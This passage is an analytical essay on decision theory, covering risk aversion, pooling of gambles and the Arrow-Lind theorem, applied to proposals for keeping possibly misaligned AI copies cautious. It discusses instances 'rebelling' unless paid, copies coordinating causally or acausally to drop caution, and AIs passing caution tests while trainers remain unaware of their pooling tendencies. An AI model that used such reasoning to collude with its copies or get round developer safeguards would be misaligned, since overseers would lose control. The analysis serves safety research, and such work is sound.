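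Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds the same pattern more widely. An agent with constant relative risk aversion of 2 needs wealth of $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Much of that increase is needed because eleven bets could lose $1,100. But Whelan also finds that some agents prefer fewer bets than they can afford. An agent with relative risk aversion of 1.5 and wealth of $1,719 would accept twelve bets with $110 to win and $100 to lose, but would prefer six.

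Samuelson's colleague is easier to defend outside expected utility theory. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent's caution can come from how it weights probabilities instead of from its utility function. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the gamble from the running example is worth −$600 + $1,600 × ¼ = −$200, so the agent refuses it. The same agent accepts five of these gambles as a package, which is worth about $16.

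| Agent, starting from zero | 1 gamble | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | +$200 | +$400 | +$1,000 | +$2,000 | +$200,000 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | −$531 | −$1,061 | −$2,653 | −$5,307 | −$530,685 |
| Counts debt double | −$50 | +$100 | +$688 | +$1,688 | +$200,000 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | −$200 | −$200 | +$16 | +$590 | +$185,700 |

These differences matter for a trained model because it will follow the CARA curve only approximately. Suppose an AI follows the curve exactly down to a debt of $1,000, but beyond that point each further dollar of debt is only as bad for it as the one before. In tests with single gambles at modest stakes, it behaves just like a true CARA agent, and it values the running gamble at the same −$531. Yet it will accept a series of about 340 or more running gambles. A CARA agent rejects the series however long it is because of how it values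 very large losses, which developers can hardly include in training.

### The long-run argument for ignoring risk

Several philosophers have turned the colleague's reasoning into an argument against acting on risk aversion at all. Zhao imagines a city where 1,000 people have caught a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response, but if disease agencies faced a hundred such outbreaks, always choosing the risky response would have a 97.2% chance of saving more people than always choosing the safe one.

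Wilkinson sets out a general version of the argument, adapted from Johanna Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). With Zhao's conditions added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's choices under uncertainty come in long series, with largely independent outcomes.
2. Over a long series, the average result of an option settles close to its expected value.
3. An agent that isn't extremely risk-averse therefore prefers a policy of always choosing the highest expected value to a more cautious policy.
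4. An agent should make each choice in line with the policy it prefers for the whole series.
5. So even a cautious agent should choose by expected value each time.

The series can consist of different gambles. Zhao counts all the decisions that a person makes in a lifetime, or that everyone makes together. For copies of one AI, the series would consist of the copies' separate choices. The average total has to grow faster than its spread. A hundred of the gambles in the running example pay $20,000 on average with a standard deviation of $8,000, while ten thousand pay $2 million with a standard deviation of $80,000.

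Zhao relies on Ross's result to get from there to a preference about policies. The result excludes exponential utility, which Zhao accepts on the grounds that such agents are extraordinarily risk-averse. That is a fair description for α = 0.01, since the AI would rather lose $1,000 for certain than take a 1 in 20,000 risk of losing $2,000.

But the exclusion covers every CARA agent, even very mildly risk-averse ones. An AI with α = 0.000001 takes the running gamble on its own, but it will refuse any number of independent gambles that each offer an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. Because its utility function is exponential, the argument doesn't apply to it, even though it is only slightly averse to ordinary risks. So developers who choose CARA don't also need to choose a high coefficient to prevent an AI from using this argument to abandon its caution.

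### Judging the series or the single choice

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether an agent should follow its preferred policy when it faces a single choice. The risk-weighted AI with r(p) = p² shows why this is difficult. It would accept five running gambles as a package, but suppose someone offers them one at a time and reveals each result before the next offer.

When the AI reaches the fifth gamble, it knows the results of the other four. It values this last one at −$200 however rich it has become, so it will refuse. If it foresees this, the fourth gamble is effectively the last, and it will refuse that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier gamble, so the AI takes none, although it would have preferred to take all five.

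Philosophers call it sophisticated choice when an agent decides this way, by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. Zhao instead recommends resolute choice, in which the agent adopts the best plan for the series and sticks to it, even when a single choice goes against its preference at the time. Someone who exercises for their health similarly has to put up with momentary discomfort. Zhao holds that an agent has made a mistake if it ends up with a worse plan when a better one was available.

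The argument for resolute choice gives some people near the end of life no reason to change, because they may have too few decisions left for the results to average out. A young doctor and an old one could then have different duties in the same outbreak, only because the young one has more decisions ahead. Zhao accepts this awkward consequence. It is also unclear why an agent should follow a plan it now disagrees with when nobody is enforcing it. Zhao answers that an agent who ignores its long-term plans hardly counts as one agent persisting through time. This seems meaningful for people but much less clear for an AI instance that runs for an hour.

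Some agents don't need this kind of resolve. Suppose someone offers two gambles, one after the other, to the AI that counts debt double. It will accept the second whether it won or lost the first. It can foresee this, so it accepts the first as well. Wilkinson points out more generally that sophisticated choice often leads cautious agents to choose by expected value early in a long series and to become cautious again near the end.

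Stefánsson traces the difference to a principle called event-wise dominance. Under this principle, if you prefer A to B assuming some event happens, and also assuming it doesn't, you should prefer A to B before you know which. Whatever the results of the first four gambles, the risk-weighted AI would rather not add a fifth, so by this principle it should prefer a package of four to a package of five. But it prefers the package of five, which it values at +$16, to the package of four, which it values at −$75. Expected utility maximisers never violate the principle.

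Stefánsson doesn't think the violation is irrational. The fifth gamble wins in some possible outcomes, which gives the AI a reason to want it. But an agent that rejects the principle can judge a gamble differently depending on whether it considers the gamble alone or as part of a bundle. To defend its caution, it would have to justify considering its gambles one at a time. A CARA agent doesn't have this problem with independent gambles, because the value of the bundle is the sum of the values of its parts.

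### Whether real series are long enough

Even agents that would accept an endless series of gambles may need thousands of them before they prefer to gamble. Wilkinson compares a charity that is certain to cure one person of blindness with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble cures slightly more people on average. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured still prefers the sure cure when it faces the choice 2,540 times. If its utility is ln(v + 1), where v is the number cured, it must face the choice about 5,060 times before it prefers the gamble.

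Wilkinson says the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² needs only 11 repetitions to prefer the gambles, which seems to be an error. This agent values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws. It therefore values 11 repetitions at barely more than one person cured, compared with 11 cured for certain under the safe option. It would need about 320,000 repetitions to prefer the gambles.

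The same agent needs only five running gambles because their average gain is much larger relative to their standard deviation. The running gamble gains $200 on average with a standard deviation of $800, a ratio of 1 to 4. The risky charity gains a hundredth of a cure on average with a standard deviation of about ten cures, a ratio of roughly 1 to 1,000. The number of repetitions needed grows with the square of the ratio of standard deviation to average gain, so a very risky gamble with a small average gain must be repeated a great many times before the gain shows.

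Some decisions also have far higher stakes than the rest of the series. Wilkinson's examples include choosing a career and Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons. A lifetime of small bets does little to offset a risk of that size, and Ross's result doesn't apply to series in which one gamble is so much larger than the rest. Zhao replies that the argument still covers almost all decisions. Wilkinson thinks the exceptions are the decisions where it matters most to have the right theory, and this seems the stronger point. An AI could choose by expected value in a million small matters and still be cautious about the one large gamble its developers were worried about.

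A longer series of bets doesn't help if the outcomes aren't independent. Zhao notes that if one coin toss decided all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the colleague would either win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and nobody who refused a single bet would want that.

### A thousand gambles shared by a thousand AIs

Now suppose that n identical CARA agents each take one independent gamble and divide the total equally. Each member receives (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n, and values it at

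−(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n)) = −(n/α) × ln(average of e^(−αX/n)).

The right-hand side is also the formula for a pool's value when it splits a single gamble n ways. Each member therefore judges every gamble as an agent with risk-aversion coefficient α/n would judge it alone. For α = 0.01, the running gamble becomes acceptable at 16 members, the same number as when the pool splits a single gamble.

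| Arrangement | Total value |
|---|---|
| One AI takes one gamble | −$531 |
| One AI takes a thousand gambles | −$530,685 |
| A thousand AIs take one gamble each and keep their own results | −$530,685 |
| A thousand AIs split one gamble | +$197 |
| A thousand AIs take one gamble each and divide the total | +$197,000 |

Adding gambles makes the total a thousand times larger, and only dividing it among the members turns it from a loss into a gain. In the last arrangement, each AI still receives $200 on average, but the standard deviation of its result falls from $800 to about $25.

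A pool that splits a single gamble has reason to stop admitting newcomers for free once it has 31 members. But a newcomer who brings a gamble adds as much to the pool as it takes out. If every newcomer does so, the value to each member keeps rising towards $200, and even members who care only about themselves have no reason to turn newcomers away.

The pool can also take more than one gamble per member. A thousand of these AIs have a joint risk tolerance of $100,000, which limits the size of any single gamble they will take but not the number of independent ones. Each additional gamble they have running adds another $197 to the total, as long as the members can cover their losses. Only a very large gamble, or many gambles that depend on the same event, will use up their joint tolerance.

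Insurance companies take on many risks and also divide them among many owners. Samuelson thought the dividing is what reduces each owner's risk, but that people often credit the number of risks instead. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the range of its possible losses. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the most that each owner can lose stays the same, and a heavy loss becomes less likely. The owners could also reduce their risk without insuring more ships, by each selling half their shares to someone new.

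Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets at a hundredth of the size, each with $2 to win and $1 to lose. The AI with α = 0.01 also prefers the small bets. It values a hundred of them at +$49, nearly their average payoff of $50, and a hundred of the original bets at −$3,554.

Zhao suggests that an insurer could rationally sell many policies even if it were as risk-averse as its customers. That isn't true of a CARA insurer with a single owner. An AI holding the running gamble would pay up to $531 to get rid of it, and another AI with the same coefficient would want at least $531 for each gamble, whether it took on one or a thousand. A company owned by a thousand of these AIs would instead pay up to $197 for each of the thousand gambles. The customers of a mutual insurer are its owners, so a thousand AIs that insured one another in this way would be the pool in the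 last row of the table.

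## Whether each copy cares about its own resources or all copies' resources

Copies of the cautious AI share risk better when each cares only about its own money. A thousand such copies would split the running gamble, which is worth +$197 to them as a group. If they cared equally about everyone's money, they would refuse to split it, because they would value it at −$531, as a single copy does.

Forethought distinguishes the two cases to work out what a developer would have to pay. With zero caring, every instance needs its own 10 cents a day to keep it from rebelling, so a million instances would cost $100,000 a day. With equal caring, paying 10 cents a day to any one instance keeps all of them cooperative. Forethought recommends paying every instance, which works in either case and costs little compared with the value of their labour. Equal caring would be cheaper for the developer, and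 it is also the case in which pooling doesn't work for CARA agents.

### Why CARA copies with a common goal stay cautious

Suppose n copies split a gamble X equally. A copy that cares only about its own resources has utility 1 − e^(−αX/n), so it becomes less risk-averse about X as n grows. A copy that cares equally about all copies' resources counts the total, X, so its utility is 1 − e^(−αX) regardless of n.

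If a thousand copies that each care about all copies' resources lose 60 cents each, every one of them is hurt as much as if it had lost the whole $600 itself. Sharing a risk helps an agent only if it can pass part of the loss to someone whose losses matter less to it than its own.

Suppose 16 self-interested copies want to take a gamble, but a seventeenth, which cares equally about all 17, opposes it. The 16 can't win its consent with a side payment, because moving money from one copy to another leaves the total unchanged. If the decision had to be unanimous, the seventeenth would block the gamble whatever they offered, so the others would have to go ahead without that copy.

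With logarithmic utility, equal caring has the opposite effect. A logarithmic agent takes larger risks as it gets richer, and a copy that cares equally about everyone's money treats it all as its own. Twenty logarithmic copies with $100 each would each act as if they had $2,000. Any one of them would take the running gamble at full size without a pool, provided it could draw on the others' money to cover a loss. CARA agents' willingness to take risks doesn't depend on wealth, so counting the other copies' money as their own doesn't make them bolder.

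Whether copies care about each other's resources probably depends on what they ultimately want. Forethought's usual example of a misaligned AI wants paperclips to exist and doesn't mind who makes them. Five dollars buys the same number of paperclips whichever copy spends it, so each copy would by default care about the total resources of all copies. Other copies' money doesn't help a copy that wants to finish its own task or keep itself running. Among CARA agents, pooling is therefore mainly a concern when the AIs have self-centred goals.

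### Copies that care a little about each other

Many instances might fall somewhere between the two extremes. Let κ be the value an instance puts on a dollar going to another instance, where a dollar of its own counts as 1. If n copies split X equally, each one values its own share, X/n, plus κ times the n − 1 other shares. That comes to

X × (1 + κ(n − 1)) / n,

so each copy votes as a single agent would if it faced the whole of X with the coefficient

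α(1 + κ(n − 1)) / n.

This coefficient is α/n when κ = 0, as in an ordinary pool, and α when κ = 1. For κ between 0 and 1, it falls as the pool grows, but never below ακ. Dividing the gamble unequally doesn't help, because equal shares are still efficient for identical copies with κ below 1.

A single CARA agent accepts the running gamble only if its risk-aversion coefficient is below about 0.00065. With α = 0.01, ακ exceeds this threshold when κ is above about 6.5%, and then no pool is large enough to make the gamble acceptable.

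| Caring weight κ | Smallest pool that accepts | Value to 1,000 copies | Limit for ever larger pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | +$197 | +$200 |
| 1% | 18 | +$165 | +$168 |
| 5% | 63 | +$41 | +$44 |
| 10% | none | −$93 | −$91 |
| 50% | none | −$462 | −$461 |
| 100% | none | −$531 | −$531 |

An infinitely large pool with caring weight κ behaves like a pool of 1/κ self-interested copies. At κ = 1%, that is 100 copies with a joint risk tolerance of $10,000. A million self-interested copies have a joint tolerance of $100 million. If each valued the others' dollars at one cent each, that tolerance would fall by 99.99%, to about $10,000, and adding more copies would barely raise it.

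These thresholds stay the same if each copy brings its own gamble to the pool, because the copies judge each independent gamble with the same coefficient.

These calculations assume a utility function and don't establish what κ is in any real model. The training that Forethought proposes wouldn't reveal κ either, because a CARA agent makes the same choices about its own gambles however much it cares about other instances. An AI could therefore pass every test of its caution without its trainers learning whether its copies would pool risk. Dhoot and colleagues train models on a written constitution that describes CARA over "an agent's resources", which could mean the resources of one instance or of all instances.

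### Caring about copies' money or about their welfare

An instance could also care equally about all copies by applying its utility function to each copy's dollars separately and adding up the utilities. The calculation above instead adds up everyone's dollars and applies the function to the total. The two methods give opposite results. If the copies split the running gamble a thousand ways, each copy's small share is worth taking, so the sum of their utilities rises. Under this method, a pool of 16 will accept the gamble at any value of κ, including 1.

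Both kinds of agent fit Forethought's definition of equal caring as long as the copies are equally rich. Forethought remarks that an AI might see other instances' resources as part of its own wealth. This remark and the paperclip example both suggest that the AI would add up dollars across copies, but a trained model might not care in that way.

A simple choice would distinguish an instance that adds up the copies' dollars from one that adds up their utilities. The instance chooses between two coin flips. The first gives two other copies either $100 each or nothing, and the second decides which one of them gets $100. An instance that adds up dollars prefers the second, because it makes the total certain. An instance that adds up utilities is indifferent, because each copy has an even chance of $100 either way.

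Training copies to care about each other could prevent pooling only if they cared in the right way. Training them to want every copy to do well could leave pooling just as attractive as before.

### One copy's choice as evidence about the others

If each copy cares about the total resources of all copies, there is also an argument for risk neutrality that doesn't require pooling. It depends on how an agent should treat the evidence its own choice provides.

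*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, illustrates the difference between causal and evidential decision theory with two boxes. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a highly reliable predictor expected you to take only box B, and is empty if the predictor expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, you should choose based on what your choice causes. The doses are already in place, so you should take both boxes, which always gets you one more dose than taking only box B. Evidential decision theory instead favours taking only box B, because that choice is strong evidence that the box is full.

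*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that anyone who accepts the evidential theory must in practice be risk-neutral about moral decisions. The argument starts from the premise that a very large world contains a great many decision-makers who are similar to you and face similar choices. Even if each one's choice is only weakly correlated with yours, your choice is evidence about what a vast number of them will choose. For people, this relies on strangers in distant parts of the universe, but it is much less speculative for instances of one model, because they run on the same weights and often get nearly the same prompt.

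One could object that your inclination, which you notice before you choose, already gives you the evidence about the other copies, so the choice itself adds nothing. Wilkinson replies that similar agents also respond to their inclinations in similar ways, and you find out how you respond only by choosing. This reply is a little weaker for language models because they usually pick their words partly at random, and the randomness differs between instances. A choice that came down to chance is therefore no evidence about the other copies.

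The argument also requires the chooser to care about the outcomes of others' choices. Wilkinson bases this on two moral claims, that a life saved far away counts as much as one saved nearby and that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everything in it. Copies with κ = 1 meet this requirement without any moral theory.

If an agent treats its choice as evidence of what correlated decision-makers will choose, and cares about the total outcome across all of them, then choosing a gamble amounts to choosing it n times, once for each decision-maker. Wilkinson then relies on the long-run results that Samuelson's colleague had in mind, which show that agents with most kinds of risk aversion prefer the gamble with the higher expected value over enough independent repetitions. The agent should therefore take that gamble even if it will never be offered another.

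### How many copies it takes to change the verdict

In Wilkinson's example, you can either save one person from drowning for certain, or spin a roulette wheel with 37 numbers and save 38 people if it lands on zero. The wheel saves slightly more people on average, 38/37 or about 1.03. Suppose your utility is the square root of the number saved. The certain rescue then has a utility of 1, and the wheel has an expected utility of √38/37, or about 0.17, so if you were alone you would save the one person.

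Now suppose that n agents all choose as you do, each with a separate wheel.

| Agents choosing alike | Utility if all choose the certain rescue | Utility if all spin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 9.47 |
| 1,000 | 31.62 | 31.90 |

The square-root agent starts to prefer the gamble once there are about 360 agents. Wilkinson says 1,000 repetitions are enough both for this agent and for one who follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p². But the risk-weighted agent would value 1,000 spins at about 917 lives, less than the 1,000 available for certain, and would need about 16,500 repetitions to prefer the gamble.

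For the square-root agent, caring about the total matters more than the evidence its choice gives about others' choices. A strict causal decision theorist with the same utility function would also spin the wheel if it knew that other people had already saved 333 lives and that its choice wouldn't influence them, because one more life or 38 more is a small change to a total that size. A square-root agent becomes more willing to gamble as the total grows, wherever the total comes from. An AI of this kind could therefore lose its caution just by counting its copies' resources, even if it didn't use evidential decision theory.

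An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), by contrast, either spins the wheel at the first offer or declines no matter how many others make the same choice. Wilkinson lists CARA as an exception to the finite version of the argument, along with cases where the two options have equal averages or there are too few repetitions.

### Agreement in place of evidence

Forethought says that copies of a model might agree to act risk-neutrally "either causally or acausally", meaning by communicating or by each inferring from its own choice what the others will do. Because copies can talk to each other, they may not need to rely on that inference.

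If the copies all value the same total, they have no conflict of interest, and an agreement needs no enforcement. Suppose there are 20,000 of the risk-weighted agents from the rescue example. If all the others save one person for certain, a copy that spins the wheel makes a certain total uncertain. It values its spin at 0.03 of a life, so it prefers to save one person too. If all the others spin, the total is already uncertain and one more spin barely widens the range, so the copy prefers to spin. Whichever policy they are all following, no copy wants to be the only one to switch. But they all prefer that everyone spins, and one message proposing it is enough to get them all to do so.

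That makes the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory less important for AIs than for Wilkinson's scattered strangers. Even if a developer trained an AI to follow causal decision theory strictly, its copies could still act risk-neutrally if they share a goal, have the right kind of risk aversion and can communicate briefly.

### Objections to the many-copies argument

Pooling works only if the repetitions are largely independent. Wilkinson considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a strategy with an even chance of saving three or none. If the strategy works for one agent, that may be a sign that it works for all of them. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of the total number of lives saved. If the results are independent, two agents are enough to make the risky strategy better, with an expected utility of 1.48 compared with 1.41 for two certain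 rescues. If one coin decides all the results, n agents save either 3n lives or none, and the expected utility is 0.87√n compared with √n for n certain rescues, so the risky strategy is worse however many agents there are.

Wilkinson answers that a version of the law of large numbers still holds if the correlation between agents' outcomes fades as the agents get further apart. That condition is reasonable for strangers spread across the universe, although even they may face some of the same unknowns. It is much less reasonable for copies of one model, because they can all misjudge the same kind of investment, however far apart they are.

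Some agents may also be anti-correlated with you, so that your taking a gamble is evidence that they won't. The argument still holds as long as these agents are a minority. Wilkinson thinks they probably are, because the people you have met are more often like you than reliably opposite to you, and it would be a strange coincidence if the rest of the universe were different. The objection seems even weaker for copies of a model, which have no obvious reason to do the opposite of each other unless someone has assigned them opposing roles.

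The objection from self-interest is the most serious one for AIs. Wilkinson limits the conclusion to moral decisions because someone choosing for their own benefit may ignore what happens to others. Suppose a self-interested copy learns that a million others will gamble if it does. If each copy keeps its own results, it still faces one full-size gamble and still values it at −$531. Neither evidence about what the other copies will do nor an agreement with them changes this until someone offers to share the results.

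### Whether CARA copies escape the argument

Forethought concludes that CARA preferences are "reflectively stable", meaning that an AI that thought hard about them would find no reason to give them up. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it can't be led through a series of individually acceptable trades that leave it certain to be worse off. If its probabilities are coherent, the same is true of a set of bets. Forethought also counts CARA's immunity to the long-run and many-copies arguments in its favour. It accepts that real AIs, which can only approximate CARA, may still be vulnerable to all these problems, but argues that changing their preferences wouldn't fix this.

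In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's proposal, a commenter doubts that any ultimate goal would produce CARA over resources. If an AI expected a winner-takes-all war, money would be nearly worthless to it until it had almost enough to win, and then very valuable. Thornley agrees that this would be true in such a case, but thinks the case is unlikely. He argues that the AI would be cautious again if it saw even a small chance that money could soften a defeat.

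Forethought's claim about the many-copies argument is correct for any finite number of copies that value one common total. If a thousand copies each take the running gamble, each copy values the resulting total at −$530,685. The copies therefore have no reason to agree to gamble, and evidence that the others will choose the same way makes gambling less attractive to each copy.

One version of Wilkinson's argument is meant to apply even to CARA agents. Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many agents like you. To compare infinite totals, Wilkinson draws a sphere around any point, adds up the difference in value between two outcomes inside it, and lets the sphere grow. If one outcome has the higher total in every large enough sphere, whatever the starting point, it is better. With infinitely many independent gambles, the option with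 the higher average turns out better in this sense with probability 1, so an agent doesn't need to tolerate any risk to prefer it.

Wilkinson thinks the conclusion holds even if you give an infinite universe a probability of only 0.001, unless your attitude to risk is bizarre. CARA is bizarre in the required way because its utility can't rise above 1, so an AI starting from nothing values even an infinite gain at 1 at most. Suppose the AI thinks that, if the universe is finite, there are ten correlated copies including itself. Taking the running gamble ten times then has an average utility of about −10²³, so the AI would refuse unless it put the chance of a finite universe below about one in 10²³. The same utility function already leads the AI to similar choices, such as preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

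Self-interested copies that share their results, however, can pool risk even if their CARA preferences are stable. Samuelson's theorem, on which Forethought's claim rests, is about an agent that dislikes every gamble in a set. A copy in a pool of a thousand faces only a thousandth of each gamble, and it likes all of these shares, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The claim also fails for copies that care slightly about each other, even if each copy keeps its own results. At κ = 1%, a copy values its own gamble at −$531. It values another copy's gamble at +$1.68, because that gamble matters to it only as one with $10 to gain and $6 to lose. With 316 other copies, these small gains together outweigh the large loss, so every copy would rather they all gambled than none did. This takes about 2,700 copies at κ = 0.1% and about 170 at 3%. Above 6.5%, a copy dislikes the others' gambles too,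 and the effect disappears.

These copies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each wants all the others to gamble but would do $531 better by refusing to gamble itself. A causal reasoner therefore refuses, unless the copies have an enforceable agreement. An evidential reasoner treats its own refusal as evidence that the others will refuse too, and gambles if the correlation is strong enough. If its choice to gamble raised each other copy's chance of gambling by only ten percentage points, κ = 1% would require roughly 3,200 copies instead of 317. Among CARA agents, the choice of decision theory matters most in this case.

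An AI might be unsure which theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent with this uncertainty should usually follow the evidential theory, even if it thinks the causal theory is considerably more likely. The presence of correlated agents raises the stakes of its choice under the evidential theory but not under the causal one, so a sensible agent hedges towards the evidential theory. With 10,000 copies and κ = 1%, gambling is worth about +$16,300 under the evidential theory if all the copies choose alike, and −$531 under the causal theory. If the AI weights these dollar values by its confidence in each theory, even 10% confidence in the evidential theory is enough to make it gamble.

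But a CARA agent would weigh the theories by utility. It values $16,300 at just under 1 unit and would lose about 201 units by taking the gamble alone. It would gamble only if it were more than 99.5% confident in the evidential theory, and adding another million copies would barely lower that threshold.

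## Risks that all members share

A thousand copies of the cautious AI will each take the running gamble and split the total if a separate coin flip decides each result, but not if a single flip decides them all. Most groups fall between these two cases because their members' results depend partly on the same events. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two results move together. It is 0 for independent gambles and 1 for identical gambles decided by a single flip.

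### How much correlation a pool can tolerate

Suppose n members each bring a gamble with variance σ², and every two gambles have correlation ρ. The variance of the total has two parts. Each gamble adds its own variance, σ², and each of the n(n − 1) ways of matching one gamble with another adds ρσ². A member receives the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

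As the pool grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero and the variance of each member's share approaches ρσ². If each gamble has a standard deviation of $800 and each pair of gambles has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a member's share cannot fall below about $253, however large the pool is.

To see what a CARA pool would accept, it helps to switch to normally distributed gambles, for which the mean minus half of α times the variance is the exact certainty equivalent. Give them the same mean and standard deviation as the running gamble, $200 and $800. A single AI with α = 0.01 values one of these at −$3,000 instead of −$531, because a normally distributed gamble can lose far more than $600. In a pool, each member values its share at

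$200 − $3,200 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

This is positive only if the expression in brackets is below 200/3,200, or 6.25%. The expression never falls below the correlation ρ, so if ρ is 6.25% or more, a pool of any size will refuse.

| Correlation | Smallest pool that accepts | Value to each of 1,000 members | Limit for ever larger pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | +$197 | +$200 |
| 1% | 19 | +$165 | +$168 |
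| 5% | 77 | +$37 | +$40 |
| 6.25% | none | −$3 | $0 |
| 10% | none | −$123 | −$120 |
| 40% | none | −$1,082 | −$1,080 |
| 100% | none | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |

Correlation limits a pool in the same way as copies caring about each other's dollars. The formula for the caring weight κ has the same bracketed expression, with κ in place of the correlation ρ. The two together limit a pool more than either does alone. If both are 1%, a pool accepts these gambles when it has between 25 and 402 members and refuses them when it has more. In a larger pool, each copy cares about the total loss of so many others that it refuses the gamble because of the small part of the risk that all members share.

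The 6.25% threshold is specific to normally distributed gambles. For the running gamble, the threshold depends on where the correlation comes from. In one case, separate coins usually decide the gambles, but there is a small chance that one coin will decide them all. The correlation equals that chance, and even a very large pool refuses if the correlation is above about 0.43%. In another case, the coins are always separate but might share a bias, so that every member's chance of winning is either 33% or 67%. The correlation is about 11%, and a very large pool is indifferent between accepting and refusing. CARA agents mind large losses far more than small ones, so a rare event that costs every member $600 is worse for them than a shared bias that costs each member $69.

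### Stakes that stay fixed and stakes that grow

A pool can still accept an all-or-nothing risk if the stake is small enough relative to the pool's size, as when a thousand copies of an AI split one ongoing gamble. Each member's share of a fixed stake shrinks as more members join.

Adding members doesn't reduce the amount each one has at risk if every new member brings another gamble on the same coin flip. A thousand members will accept at most 65 gambles at once on a single flip, which puts $39 at risk for each member.

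Pooling still works if the common stake grows more slowly than the membership. Suppose 10,000 members have 100 gambles that depend on the same coin flip, and a million members have 1,000. The larger pool has ten times as much at stake, but each of its members risks 60 cents instead of $6. Whether pooling works for copies of an AI therefore depends on how much each new copy adds to the common bet. If a developer has ten times as many copies trade on the same forecast, each with the same sum, the total at stake also grows tenfold and each copy's share of the risk stays the same.

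### Why a government might ignore risk

In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied the fixed-stake case to public spending. They argued that a government can judge a risky project by its average payoff alone if it spreads the gains or losses over enough taxpayers.

The total cost of the risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, as it does when a large pool splits one gamble. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of two people who share a project and each bear a quarter of its variance. Gallagher and Snow point out that the fall in the total matters more than the fall in each person's risk, since many small costs could still add up to a large one.

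In a passage quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, Arrow and Lind write that it is "the risk-spreading aspect of government investment that is essential to this ...", not the government's ability to combine many investments. Samuelson made the same point about insurance companies.

*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) lists the conditions the theorem needs. The government must take all the project's benefits, pay all its costs and pass on the net result through taxes. This result must be independent of what each taxpayer would have earned without the project, and each taxpayer's share of it must shrink towards zero as the population grows.

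Their proof shows why the project's payoff must be independent of taxpayers' other income. A taxpayer with other income x gains from a very small share with payoff r if the average of r × u′(x) is positive, where u′(x) is the value of an extra dollar at that income. If r and x are independent, this average equals the average of r multiplied by the average of u′(x). Since the average of u′(x) is always positive, the taxpayer gains whenever the average payoff is positive. If the project tends to pay when the taxpayer is already well off, it is worth less than its average payoff because an extra dollar is worth less to them then.

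Foldes and Rees think that independence is unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns rise and fall with national income. The tax system can also tie a project's benefits to people's incomes, even when its returns are independent of them. If the government uses the proceeds to cut the rate of income tax, people gain most from the cut when their incomes are high, which is when they need it least.

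### Gambles that move with members' other income

Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, works out what remains when a very large number of people share a project that isn't independent of their incomes. The project's own variance stops mattering, but its covariance with their incomes does not. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) For identical CARA agents and normally distributed risks, the project is worth

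average payoff − α × covariance with a member's other income.

Suppose an enormous pool splits one gamble with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $800. Each member has α = 0.01 and other income with a standard deviation of $100. If the correlation between the gamble and each member's other income is 0.25, their covariance is 20,000, which lowers the gamble's value to the pool by $200, to zero. At a correlation of 0.5, the gamble is worth −$200. Splitting it among more members doesn't help, because each share adds less risk to a member's income but there are proportionally more shares.

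If the correlation is −0.25, the same gamble is worth $400, twice its average payoff, because it tends to pay when the members are short of money. The OECD gives a similar example of a farmer who earns £5,000 in a normal year and £4,000 in a flood, which has a 20% chance. A flood defence would gain the farmer £350 in a flood and cost £100 otherwise. It loses £10 on average, but by the OECD's approximation it is worth £1.60 to a farmer with logarithmic utility.

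Magill also gives an example in which splitting the risk fails even without correlation. The agents have logarithmic utility and no income except their shares of the project, so new members bring no wealth.

Baumstark and Gollier argue in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that the theorem holds only for projects whose benefits are independent of the risk to the economy as a whole. In their view, officials wrongly applied it to other projects, which helped expand the public sector in several Western countries. Arrow and Lind had stated the condition themselves, and Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, quotes their remark that the results depend on returns "being independent of other components of national income".

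A project's beta measures how strongly its benefits rise and fall with the economy's total consumption. According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires planners to adjust for it. French planners discount future benefits at 1.2% a year, plus 2% times the project's beta. Norway made a similar adjustment for large projects until 2012, when an official report recommended a single rate, partly because interested parties could influence the estimates.

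Gollier estimates that using one discount rate for every project costs the equivalent of 15% to 45% of global wealth, depending on the rate. The upper figure assumes that everyone uses the riskless interest rate and that only 60% of the projects that pass the test go ahead. These figures come from a calibrated model of an economy with rare disasters, so their exact size is uncertain, but planners who ignore how projects move together will choose too many that fail in the same bad years. A pool of AIs could make the same mistake if it judged each small gamble separately when all of them depended on the same market.

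### Harms that everyone suffers in full

Fisher (1973), in *A paradox in the theory of public investment*, raised the case of harms that people can't divide among themselves, such as polluted air. One person breathing it doesn't reduce anyone else's exposure. Foldes and Rees make the same objection about public goods, whose benefits to each person don't shrink as the population grows. They add that some other projects, such as an electricity grid, have to grow roughly in proportion to the population.

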